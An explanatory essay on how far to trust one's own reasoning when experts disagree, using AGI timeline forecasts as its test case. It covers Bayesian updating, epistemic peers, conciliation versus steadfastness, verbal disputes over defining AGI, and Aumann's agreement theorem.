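# How far to trust your own reasoning when experts disagree, with AI timelines as the test case

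## What is the difficulty, and which ideas are needed to discuss it?

People who study the same evidence carefully often reach different conclusions, and each of them must then decide how to respond to the others' disagreement. The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies this decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers began to work on it rigorously only in this century. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are a hard test case because informed people give dates decades apart.

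Suppose Ruth, an accountant who reads carefully but has no training in computer science, comes across an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person across most intellectual work, has a good chance of arriving by 2030. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, published such an argument in March 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) restates its core claim that four things drive progress and that all four would keep working through 2028. Developers train models on very large bodies of text, reward them for successful results, let them compute for longer before they answer, and surround them with software that lets them use tools and carry out long tasks. Ruth checks each step of the argument for a weakness and finds none.

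Then she looks up what other people expect. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Many of those experts know far more about AI than Ruth does and have probably seen the argument that convinced her.

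Her position raises three questions. How strongly does the disagreement itself count against her conclusion? How strong is the argument on its own, given that it is made in ordinary language, with no proof or calculation she could check? And what should she infer from sceptics who have heard the argument and still disagree? They may have seen a flaw she missed, or they may have kept their opinion only because people rarely change their minds.

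In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher working on AI risk described the same predicament. People at least as clever as the researcher, who knew more and had thought for longer, disagreed with whatever the arguments seemed to show, and the researcher kept changing their mind with each new thing they read. The researcher put the probability of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years somewhere between 5 and 95 percent, which is honest but gives little help to anyone who has to plan. The researcher added that an argument about AI would not be very convincing without an explanation of why the experts on the other side had failed to consider it properly. On that policy, Ruth could not judge the argument at all until she had explained why the sceptics disagreed.

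### Credence, odds and calibration

Ruth can believe to some degree that AGI will come by 2030, rather than simply believing or disbelieving it. A *credence* is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. If she thinks the claim is three times as likely to be true as false, her credence is 0.75. An *AI timeline* is a set of such credences for different dates. On the same supposition that AGI comes before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a probability of 0.25 that it comes by 2039, 0.5 by 2050 and 0.75 by 2065. We can call any difference in credence a disagreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, so a person at 0.6 disagrees with a person at 0.2 even though neither is certain.

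*Odds* express a credence as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. In their course notes *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) convert a probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of q to a probability of q/(1 + q).

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day may also be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 is a single question, so its outcome can't show how well calibrated a person is, and we have to use their record on other questions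 instead.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence should change a credence by a definite amount, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are their odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A factor above 1 supports the claim, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

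Orloff and Bloom work through a medical screening test. A disease affects 0.5 percent of a population. The test detects 99 percent of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 2 percent of those who do not. For a person picked at random, the prior odds of disease are 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 49.5 to 199, about 1 to 4, and so a credence of about 0.20. Although the positive result is strong evidence of disease, the person is probably still healthy because the disease is so rare.

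An expert's opinion can replace the test result. Ruth then has to ask how likely this expert would be to say "2050" if AGI were coming by 2030, and how likely if it were not. If the expert would say 2050 in either case, out of temperament or habit, the opinion has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not move her, however eminent the expert is. The same applies to the sceptics' reaction to the argument. Ruth learns little from their dismissing it if they would dismiss a sound argument about as often as a bad one.

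When you have several pieces of evidence, you multiply their factors. Orloff and Bloom combine two signs of Marfan syndrome, a rare disease of connective tissue. One sign has a factor of 10 and the other a factor of 9, so a patient with both has a factor of 90. This works only if the signs are independent among people who have the disease and also among people who do not. Expert opinions often don't meet that condition. For example, ten people who all took their date from the same survey do not supply ten separate factors.

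### Peers, and evidence about one's own reasoning

How much an opinion should count depends on how likely its holder is to be right. An *epistemic peer* is someone who, judged before the disagreement came to light, is about as likely as you to be right on the question. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, your sister's memory of childhood holidays has proved as good as yours, but she recalls a different name for the town where your family stayed. One peer may have spent more time on the question and the other may know more of the background, so long as the advantages cancel out. Most of the experts Ruth is reading are her superiors on how AI systems work, but it is less obvious that they are her superiors on *when* AGI will arrive.

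The proviso about judging beforehand matters more than it seems to. Suppose a man is sure that the climate is warming and regards Taylor, who knows the same basic facts, as equally likely to get the question right. He may still think that if Taylor turned out to deny the warming, there would be a 95 percent chance that Taylor was the one in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with Danny, a student who knows that when he and his classmate Janice get different answers in mathematics, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong the other 20 percent. When Janice's next answer differs from his, Danny can't assume that she is probably the one in error, because their shared record covers exactly the cases in which they disagree. No such record exists for the arrival of AGI. Philosophers disagree about whether a person in Danny's place should move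 towards the peer's credence (*conciliation*) or may keep their own (*steadfastness*).

One reason a peer's opinion may matter to someone who has already seen the evidence is that it supplies *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable a person's reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) sets out the standard example. A pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the pilot still feels clear-headed, and she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, but it gives her a reason to doubt her calculation. A colleague on the ground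 with the same figures has no new reason for doubt.

For Ruth, the forecasts of 2050 may work like the reading on Aisha's altimeter. They suggest that people can reason competently about the same drivers of AI progress and reach a different conclusion. Even though the forecasts don't identify any driver that is about to fail, that should make her question her own reasoning.

It helps Ruth to keep two credences. Her *independent impression* is the credence she would hold if she ignored what other people believe; the EA Forum's *Independent impression* describes it as a belief formed without deference to others. She can use the experts' reasons in forming it, but she doesn't count the fact that they hold their opinion as evidence. Her *all-things-considered view* is the credence she holds after counting other people's beliefs as evidence. Ruth might have an independent impression of 0.6 that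 AGI will come by 2030, and an all-things-considered view of 0.25. If she lets peers and experts largely determine the second number, she is practising *epistemic modesty*.

The all-things-considered view is the natural one to act on. In discussion, Ruth's independent impression is often more useful to other people, because they can see what her own thinking adds. If everyone in a group reports a figure already adjusted towards everyone else's, the group counts the same few opinions several times and looks more certain than its evidence allows.

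Ruth's independent impression is vulnerable to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, favour and remember what supports a belief already held. Once the argument has convinced her, she saves every report of a new AI record and skims reports of abandoned projects. An economist who settled on 2050 some years ago may do the reverse, so the bias is a reason to distrust both her confidence and his lack of interest in her argument.

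### Disagreement about facts, about words and about action

Before Ruth changes her credence about the date, she needs to know what she and the experts disagree about. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether present training methods will keep producing gains until 2030. They may mean different things by "AGI". Or they may agree on the facts and the words but disagree about what governments, or Ruth herself, should do. Only a disagreement about facts gives her a reason to change her credence.

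Disputes about words can be hard to spot. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so drawing this distinction settles the dispute.

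The term "AGI" causes the same confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he has proposed a test: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. A system could pass that test in 2029 but cost ten times as much as an employee, in which case his date and the panel's could both be right.

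Other definitions fail in other ways. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the one used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because lagging robotics could delay recognition of a system that already does remote office work, and too loose because a system could qualify without being able to carry out long projects. Some forecasters give no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without specifying what would make that prediction correct.

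A simple remedy is for Ruth and an expert to avoid the word and ask instead when software will do an accountant's whole job for no more than five times an accountant's salary. If their dates now match, they only disagreed about what the word meant, but if the dates are still twenty years apart, they disagree about facts and she has to take the disagreement seriously.

Giving people a definition does not always get them that far. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. On that definition, 22.3 percent of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and 3.9 percent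 said that nobody can build it. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. But the researchers who answered "already" and those who answered "within two years" could examine the same systems, so they can hardly have disagreed only about the future. Either they interpreted "wide range" and "well-trained" differently or they rated today's systems differently, and the published answers do not show which.

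Disagreements about action work differently again, because nobody can stay neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor for whom surgery and medication seem evenly balanced. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but if she deliberates for days she has in effect chosen not to operate. We can restate any such dispute as one about whether the claim "we should operate" is true, but that claim still combines a forecast with a view of which outcomes matter most, and only the forecast bears on a timeline. Hassabis expects AGI within three years and argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better; someone else who expects AGI that soon might want rules at once for that very reason. So if an expert advises Ruth not to retrain for another career, she cannot infer that he expects AGI in 2050, because he may expect it in 2030 and think that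 retraining would not help.

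## Should you move towards an equally reliable person who disagrees?

Ruth's disagreement with the AI experts is hard to judge because she doesn't know how reliable they are about dates or how much of her evidence they have seen. Philosophers usually start from a case without those complications. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people at a restaurant who agree to add a 20 percent tip to the bill and split the total evenly. Suppose Ruth and her friend Paul are two of them, and both do the sum in their heads. Ruth becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and Paul that each owes $45. They have divided bills together for years, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both felt as sure of the sum as usual.

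Christensen concludes that Ruth should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He adds a less obvious conclusion, that she should end up giving the two answers roughly equal credence. She can still think that one of the two figures is probably right, so she doesn't have to settle on $44, which neither person reached.

### The argument for conciliation

The argument begins with the claim that Paul is Ruth's peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) means that Ruth thinks that if they disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken, as with Danny and Janice over their mathematics homework. Other philosophers define peerhood by qualities such as intelligence, thoroughness and freedom from bias, but Elga points out that Ruth could credit Paul with all of these and still expect the mistake to be his. He also makes the argument depend on her opinion of Paul's ability rather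 than on his actual ability, because she can only go by her evidence about him, which may be misleading.

Under the next premise, *Independence*, Ruth must set aside the reasoning that led her to $43 when she judges which of them has probably made a mistake. Otherwise she could argue that the share is $43, that Paul said $45, and that Paul must therefore be wrong, and she could dismiss any disagreement the same way. Christensen defends the principle with two weather forecasters who have the same training, equally good records and the same data. One arrives at a 55 percent chance of rain and the other at 45 percent. Beforehand, both should have said that if they disagreed like this, each was equally likely to be the one who had erred. Each now finds her own reasoning convincing, but she knew in advance that she would, so she learns nothing new from this about who went wrong.

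Independence still lets people dismiss many opinions. If a mother rates her son the best violinist in his school, other listeners can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which they know without having judged the boy's playing. Circumstances can also be a reason to discount an opinion. In one of Elga's examples, you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather. If Ruth knew this about Paul, and would have been 80 percent confident beforehand that any disagreement on a hot evening was his mistake, then she should be 80 percent confident that he is mistaken when they do disagree on one.

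The last premise, *equal weight*, is that if Ruth has no independent reason to blame Paul for the discrepancy, she should count his answer for as much as her own. Elga argues for this by considering what would happen if she didn't. Suppose she and Paul judge many horse races by eye without ever learning the official results, and she may be 70 percent confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, if one of them was right each time, she should be about 95 percent confident that she has the better record. After 100, she should be almost certain. She would have discovered that she is the better judge without checking any results. Elga calls this bootstrapping and thinks it absurd even if Ruth did judge most of the races correctly.

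Christensen has another argument for moving all the way to the middle. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.65 in diagnosis A and 0.35 in diagnosis B, and her colleague has the reverse. If she knows that the colleague is slightly more reliable, she should treat the patient for B, even though only her own reasoning seems convincing to her. She should therefore move more than halfway towards a colleague who is slightly more reliable, and it would be strange if she should move much less than halfway towards one who is equally reliable.

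Richard Feldman reaches a similar conclusion from the symmetry between the two people. In a passage quoted in Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Feldman considers someone as sensible and careful as you who has reviewed the same information and come to the contrary conclusion. He says that neither point of view is privileged, so both people should suspend judgement. Kelly rejects the equal weight view, but he notes that its supporters do better to speak of credences than of suspending judgement. If an atheist with a credence of 0.1 in God's existence meets an agnostic with a credence of 0.5, they can't compromise on agnosticism, because the agnostic already holds that view. Equal weight puts both at 0.3. Whether a simple average is the right way to pool credences is a separate question.

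### An answer larger than the whole bill

Now suppose Paul announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole table owes. Christensen thinks Ruth may keep almost all her confidence in $43, but it is hard to say why. Her natural reply is that one share can't be larger than the entire bill. Since that is her reason for rejecting $450, Independence seems to forbid her to use it against Paul.

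Christensen answers that Ruth can compare the kinds of reasoning she and Paul used. She applied a common-sense check, which is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and Paul almost certainly did not. If she had arrived at $450 herself and then made the check, she would have rejected her own result. She can therefore discount Paul's answer because her method is more reliable, whoever uses it.

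Being very confident in your answer is not enough to justify keeping it when an equally reliable person disagrees. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. Ruth adds up the numbers on Paul's ticket, sees that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, and remains almost certain that he has lost. Then Paul does the addition and says he has won. Unless he is joking, her confidence should fall sharply, because they both relied on mental addition and he is as good at it as she is.

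Elga handles the absurd answer with a more exact statement of the equal weight view:

your probability that you are right = your prior probability that you would be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement

"Prior" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question, whether or not you did that reasoning first. The circumstances include how confident each person is and how absurd each finds the other's answer, but not the details of the reasoning. Before looking at the bill, Ruth would have said that if she and Paul disagreed *and* his answer struck her as insane, she was much more likely to be right. So she may now favour her own answer. But if Paul finds $43 just as insane, and each of them has been right equally often in past disputes of this sort, the formula puts her chance of being right back at one half. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*,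 agrees with Christensen and Elga about the verdict but finds both their explanations wanting. He proposes one based on the difference between knowing something from reports and knowing it by direct acquaintance.

### Reasons for keeping your own answer

Some steadfast philosophers appeal to *permissivism*, the claim that one body of evidence can allow several rational credences. Kelly describes two people who share all their evidence about a hypothesis. One has a credence of 0.7 and the other a slightly lower one, and each recognises that the other's credence is reasonable. Neither seems required to move. A conciliationist who insists that they must move seems to need the opposite claim, *uniqueness*, that every body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Kelly thinks this is far too strict. In Bayesian terms, it implies that only one set of starting probabilities is rational,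 which even Bayesians who heavily constrain starting probabilities usually deny.

Permissivism doesn't help either diner, because two different shares can't be equally good answers to one division sum, and it adds nothing to the dispute about $450. It matters more for questions of judgement. Christensen replies with another pair of doctors, who differ because one gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and the other to its fit with the data. The first doctor favours an excruciating treatment. He argues that if she admits her colleague's credence has just as much support as her own, it would be wrong for her to order the treatment just because her own credence is the one she happens to hold. He adds that if the evidence allows a range of rational credences, two people who are far apart have some reason to suspect that at least one of them is outside it.

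So permissivism mainly justifies keeping small differences of opinion. Ruth's independent impression about AGI by 2030 is far from the median expert's forecast. Both could be rational if, as orthodox Bayesians hold, almost any consistent set of starting probabilities is acceptable. But then being rational would give Ruth little assurance that she is right.

Peter van Inwagen keeps his political opinions even though his opponents know all the evidence and arguments that he knows and are at least as good at evaluating them. In a sentence that Christensen quotes, he is inclined to think that he must enjoy "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. At the restaurant, this would amount to Ruth's feeling that $43 is simply right, but Paul has the same feeling about $45. She doesn't need such an insight to reject $450, since she can tell anyone her reason.

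Christensen tests the appeal to insight on two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but very occasionally go wrong. One day they look at the same number and seem to see opposite answers. Each should lose confidence, however vivid the experience, because each knows that the other is having one too. Van Inwagen may well have an insight that he can't put into words, but he would need some reason, apart from the disagreement, to think that he has it and his opponents don't.

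Kelly defended a stricter position in 2005, the *right-reasons view*, which holds that what each person should do depends on who evaluated the evidence correctly. If the share really is $43, Ruth may keep her answer and Paul has to adopt it. The view also handles the $450 case, because the bill plainly rules that answer out. Kelly supported the view by comparing two possible worlds in which people have the same arguments about Newcomb's problem, a decision-theory puzzle that divides those who study it into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". In one world opinion splits evenly, and in the other everyone happens to find the arguments for one-boxing convincing. Kelly thought that a student who had studied the arguments should be equally confident in both worlds, because the student in the unanimous world can work out that equally able people might have disagreed.

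Christensen answers that people learn something from an actual disagreement that they don't learn from a possible one. Figures that Justin (2025) takes from Carey in *More Hope for Conciliationism* illustrate this. Two copy-editors count the errors in the same articles. They agree and are right 80 percent of the time, they agree and are wrong 10 percent of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 10 percent, with each right in half of those cases. Before they compare results, each has a 0.85 probability of being right, which already takes into account that they might disagree. (Justin gives 0.8, which leaves out the cases where an editor is right and her colleague is wrong.) If they then find that they disagree, the probability drops to 0.5, and if they find that they agree, it rises to about 0.89.

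Christensen also argues that if Ruth could keep her answer just because it was correct, she could keep it even if all her companions were expert calculators and 17 of them said $45. He compares her to a doctor who has just worked out a dose when she learns that she was earlier given a drug that makes 99 percent of people get such calculations wrong. The doctor may be in the other 1 percent, and the dose may be right, but she still has to ask a colleague to check it. Even so, her position differs from that of a doctor who got the dose wrong. If Ruth is right about the bill and neither she nor Paul moves, both have ignored evidence that they might have erred, but Paul has also got the sum wrong.

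### Does conciliation ignore how well each person reasoned?

Kelly later gave up the right-reasons view, but he still holds that the original evidence matters. He describes two people who share evidence that makes a hypothesis quite unlikely. One responds correctly with a credence of 0.2, and the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported, because the result depends only on their starting credences. Averaging would be sensible for a third person who knew only the two opinions, but Kelly finds it mysterious that people who still have the evidence should reason as if they no longer had it.

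Another of his cases is more awkward for conciliationists. The evidence warrants a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. When they meet, they split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the rational credence for both of them, although neither had a good reason for such confidence before they met and nothing else has changed.

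Kelly's replacement is the *total evidence view*. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Croce summarises it as requiring each person to revise somewhat because of the disagreement while still counting the original evidence. Someone whose evidence strongly supports her opinion need move only a little. The view easily handles the $450 case, because the printed bill is stronger evidence than any result of Paul's arithmetic. Its result for $43 and $45 is less satisfactory. The figures on the bill determine the share, so whichever diner calculated correctly should apparently move less than the other, but Ruth and Paul each believe they calculated correctly.

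A conciliationist can reply that people may respond reasonably to new evidence and still end up with an unreasonable belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack owns three cats and two dogs, but when he hears a bump in the night, he decides that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. He has responded correctly to what he found, but his belief is still silly. Similarly, the two people who met at 0.8 may have responded properly to each other and still share a bad opinion.

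Kelly anticipates a similar reply, that splitting the difference is necessary for a rational opinion but doesn't guarantee one. He objects that the people who started at 0.2 and 0.8 would then hold the same credence of 0.5 on the same total evidence, yet only one of them would hold it rationally. This is a good objection to equal weight as an account of what the evidence supports, but it is much less use to Ruth at the table. If someone told the diners that whoever had calculated correctly should move less, both would move less. To benefit from the quality of her reasoning, Ruth has to find out how good it was, for instance by redoing the sum on paper, and conciliation gives her a reason to do that. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* makes the related complaint that someone who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion has no reason to re-examine her own.

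### Does conciliation defeat itself?

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject. If those philosophers are the peers of its supporters, the supporters apparently have to give it up. Justin discusses a recent version of this argument by Dixon. Dixon argues that peers should suspend belief in a claim when they recognise that they disagree about it, so they should suspend belief in conciliation, because they recognise that they disagree about that too.

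Christensen accepts that conciliation applies to itself. He says that if half of his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think the fault was theirs, it would be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident as he was. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he is significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but suspects he is still a bit more confident than it allows.

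Justin defends the view by splitting it into four separate claims, so that each objection must be directed at a specific claim. *Accuracy-Peerhood* concerns who counts as a peer, which for Justin depends on accuracy. Two copy-editors who find 76 and 70 errors in the same article may both have reasoned rationally, but they can't both be right. Justin therefore doesn't need the strict form of uniqueness that Kelly attacks, only the claim that one credence is the most accurate.

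*Independence* is the principle that Ruth ran into over the $450. Justin considers an editor, Rory, who normally regards her colleague Max as her peer on common historical knowledge. Max declares that the Black Death never happened. It seems Rory could simply reply that it did happen, and critics such as Kelly and Lord conclude that Independence is false because it rules this reply out. Justin narrows the principle so that Rory has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question, which here is reasoning from common historical knowledge. She may still appeal to an article she recently read about the plague. This is the weakest part of his defence. As he admits in a note, if Max had read the same article, Rory would again have nothing to appeal to, and surely she shouldn't start doubting the Black Death for that reason.

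In *Equal Weight*, Justin's main opponent is Enoch, who argues that people can't avoid reasoning from their own beliefs. Enoch thinks Ruth may lower her confidence in $43 a little and her opinion of Paul's reliability rather more. Justin replies that this counts the same disagreement twice. If the disagreement is a sign that Ruth may be wrong, he says, it should reduce her confidence in $43. If she has already attributed it to an error by Paul, only the general possibility of mistakes remains to reduce her confidence, and she knew about that before dinner.

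The remaining claim, *First-Order Import*, is that doubts about your reasoning should change your credence in its conclusion. Justin argues that many of the best-known objections to conciliation are objections to this claim, and so apply to every kind of higher-order evidence. Anyone who rejects it must also explain why Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, may go on trusting her fuel calculation. Justin doesn't try to prove First-Order Import, but he concludes that if higher-order evidence should change people's beliefs at all, conciliation probably follows. A person who would turn the plane round in Aisha's place has already accepted First-Order Import, which is the most disputed part of the view.

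His answer to Dixon uses the same separation. Dixon's argument assumes that peers who disagree must suspend belief. Justin finds that rule too crude, because it gives no guidance when one scientist thinks a treatment has no effect and another has already suspended judgement. In terms of credence, disagreement lowers a philosopher's confidence in conciliation without necessarily removing it. Dixon's rejoinder is that any defence of conciliation will rest on premises that some peers reject, so by conciliation's own standard nobody may rely on that defence. Justin denies that an adequate defence needs premises that no peer disputes.

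He seems right to deny it, since hardly any argument in philosophy would pass that test. Suppose a philosopher has a credence of 0.8 in conciliation, meets a peer at 0.4, and ends at 0.6. She is now less confident in the theory but still thinks it more likely true than false. Her confidence that she should conciliate in the restaurant case may be much higher than 0.6, because philosophers disagree far more about the theory than about what to do when someone equally good at arithmetic gets a different total. The self-undermining argument is therefore a good reason to hold conciliation tentatively, but not to ignore Paul.

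### Scepticism, and whom people count as peers

Van Inwagen worried that conciliation would make everyone a sceptic. On almost every question in philosophy, some people at least as well qualified as you reject your answer. If that were reason enough to give up your answer, you could hold no philosophical opinions, and he thinks the same is true of politics and religion. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

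Christensen accepts much of the consequence but denies that it is bad. Peers hardly disagree about large parts of mathematics, the sciences and the everyday picture of the world. Disagreement is common in morality, religion, politics, economics and philosophy, where the evidence is thin or people respond to it poorly. He argues that people should be less sure in those conditions. Kelly opposes him on nearly everything else but also finds it plausible that most people are too confident in their political and philosophical opinions.

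Christensen concedes that research may go better when investigators have unreasonable faith in rival hypotheses, because each then works harder on her own hypothesis. Moving towards people who disagree may therefore hurt research, but less so for someone who keeps two credences, as Ruth does. She can spend years developing the idea that her independent impression favours while her all-things-considered credence in it stays low.

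Elga avoids general scepticism in a different way. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent, well informed and honest. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights play a large part in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong, and she doesn't count her as a peer. A disagreement over a multiplication problem is connected to few other disputes. Elga concludes that in large disputes connected to many others, people tend to count as peers those who already share their views, and that conciliation rarely requires them to give up their convictions.

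Elga says Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, not listen only to her own side. He adds that political or scientific allies disagree with each other often enough for his view to require much more deference than most people show. A harder objection is that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga answers that if she did, too little of her outlook would remain for her to have any opinion of Beth's reliability in ethics. He compares this to asking what you would think of the singer Jennifer Lopez if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists. The equal weight view therefore has no implication for how Ann should respond to the larger dispute.

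Elga's point gives Ann a reason to discount Beth only if she has some other check on Beth's judgement, such as past disagreements about what a statute said or how a treatment turned out, where they looked up the answers afterwards. Elga describes no such check. Ann marks Beth down for being wrong about souls and rights, and her only evidence that Beth is wrong is her own opinion. This is very close to the bootstrapping that he called absurd in the case of the horse races. If no neutral standpoint remains, as he claims, Ann may be unable to regard Beth as her equal, but she can't regard Beth as her inferior either. Beth can make the same argument about Ann.

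Elga extends his rule to a person's own past opinions, which makes the danger easier to see. He allows people to give their earlier opinions much less weight after a religious conversion or a sudden change of philosophy, because they now think they were wrong about so much. Someone who changes sides twice has equally good grounds for ignoring her earlier opinions both times.

If Ruth dismisses the experts who predict 2050 because they also doubt that rewarding models for successful results will keep working, she is treating them as Ann treats Beth. But Ruth can test their judgment more easily than Ann can test Beth's, because some of the related questions, such as what AI systems would be able to do by 2026, now have answers. She can check who got those right without relying on her own argument about 2030.

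## How far should you move if other people's opinions are evidence?

Under the equal weight view, two people who disagree end up between the credences they started with. If they treat each other's opinions as evidence, they may end up outside that range. Suppose Ruth and Paul have each noticed a different sign of rain, and each is 80 percent confident it will rain. Together they have more evidence than either had alone, so both should become more than 80 percent confident. How far Ruth should move depends on whether Paul has evidence she lacks and whether they are likely to make the same mistakes.

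### Aumann's agreement theorem

The best-known result on this subject comes from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Two people have the same prior if they would hold the same credence given the same information. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences and trust each other make those credences common knowledge, even if they exchange none of their evidence.

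Aumann gives a small example, restated here with cards. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is either the 1 or the 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Paul learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ruth's credence is 1/2 and Paul's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they disagree. The theorem doesn't apply because Paul thinks the card might be the 3, and in that case Ruth wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

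Now Paul says "one third", which rules out the 4 for both of them. If the card were the 3, Ruth's estimate would drop to 0. She says "one half" instead, so Paul also rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has mentioned what they learned about the card.

The proof works in the same way. The public facts are everything that is common knowledge between Ruth and Paul, including their credences. Ruth might have any of several pieces of private information that fit these facts, but her credence must be the same number, q, whichever she has, or it wouldn't be public. Someone with Ruth's prior who knew only the public facts would average her credence over those possibilities, which gives q. The same reasoning applies to Paul's credence. Ruth and Paul have the same prior, so the public facts alone would give them the same credence, and their actual credences must therefore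 be equal.

The theorem allows people to agree on a figure other than the midpoint between their starting credences. In another of Aumann's examples, two people begin by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees a single toss land heads and has a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. The other sees a single tail and has a credence of 1/3. If they know that each has seen one toss, they both move to 1/2. But the second person would also have a credence of 1/3 after seeing one head and three tails. The pooled evidence would then be two heads and three tails, which supports a credence of 3/7. When neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to keep announcing revised credences until they agree. Ruth has the same difficulty with a published forecast, since she can't tell from the number alone how much evidence the forecaster had.

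### Why real people do not converge

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) compares the theorem with ordinary arguments. John and Mary see a car speed away. John says it is six years old, and Mary then says three. If they were rational and had the same prior, Mary couldn't predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below three years. If she expected it to be higher, she should already have raised her own. In practice, she can be fairly sure that he will say more than three.

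Economists and mathematicians have weakened most of Aumann's assumptions without losing the result. John and Mary don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are sincere. If they think the chance of either problem is small, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. They don't need to be perfect reasoners either, because someone who knows that her thinking is fallible has a reason to average her conclusions with other people's. They also don't need to talk forever. Cowen and Hanson cite a result by Scott Aaronson that after exchanging about a thousand bits, roughly the content of a short text message, two Bayesians have less than a 10 percent chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points.

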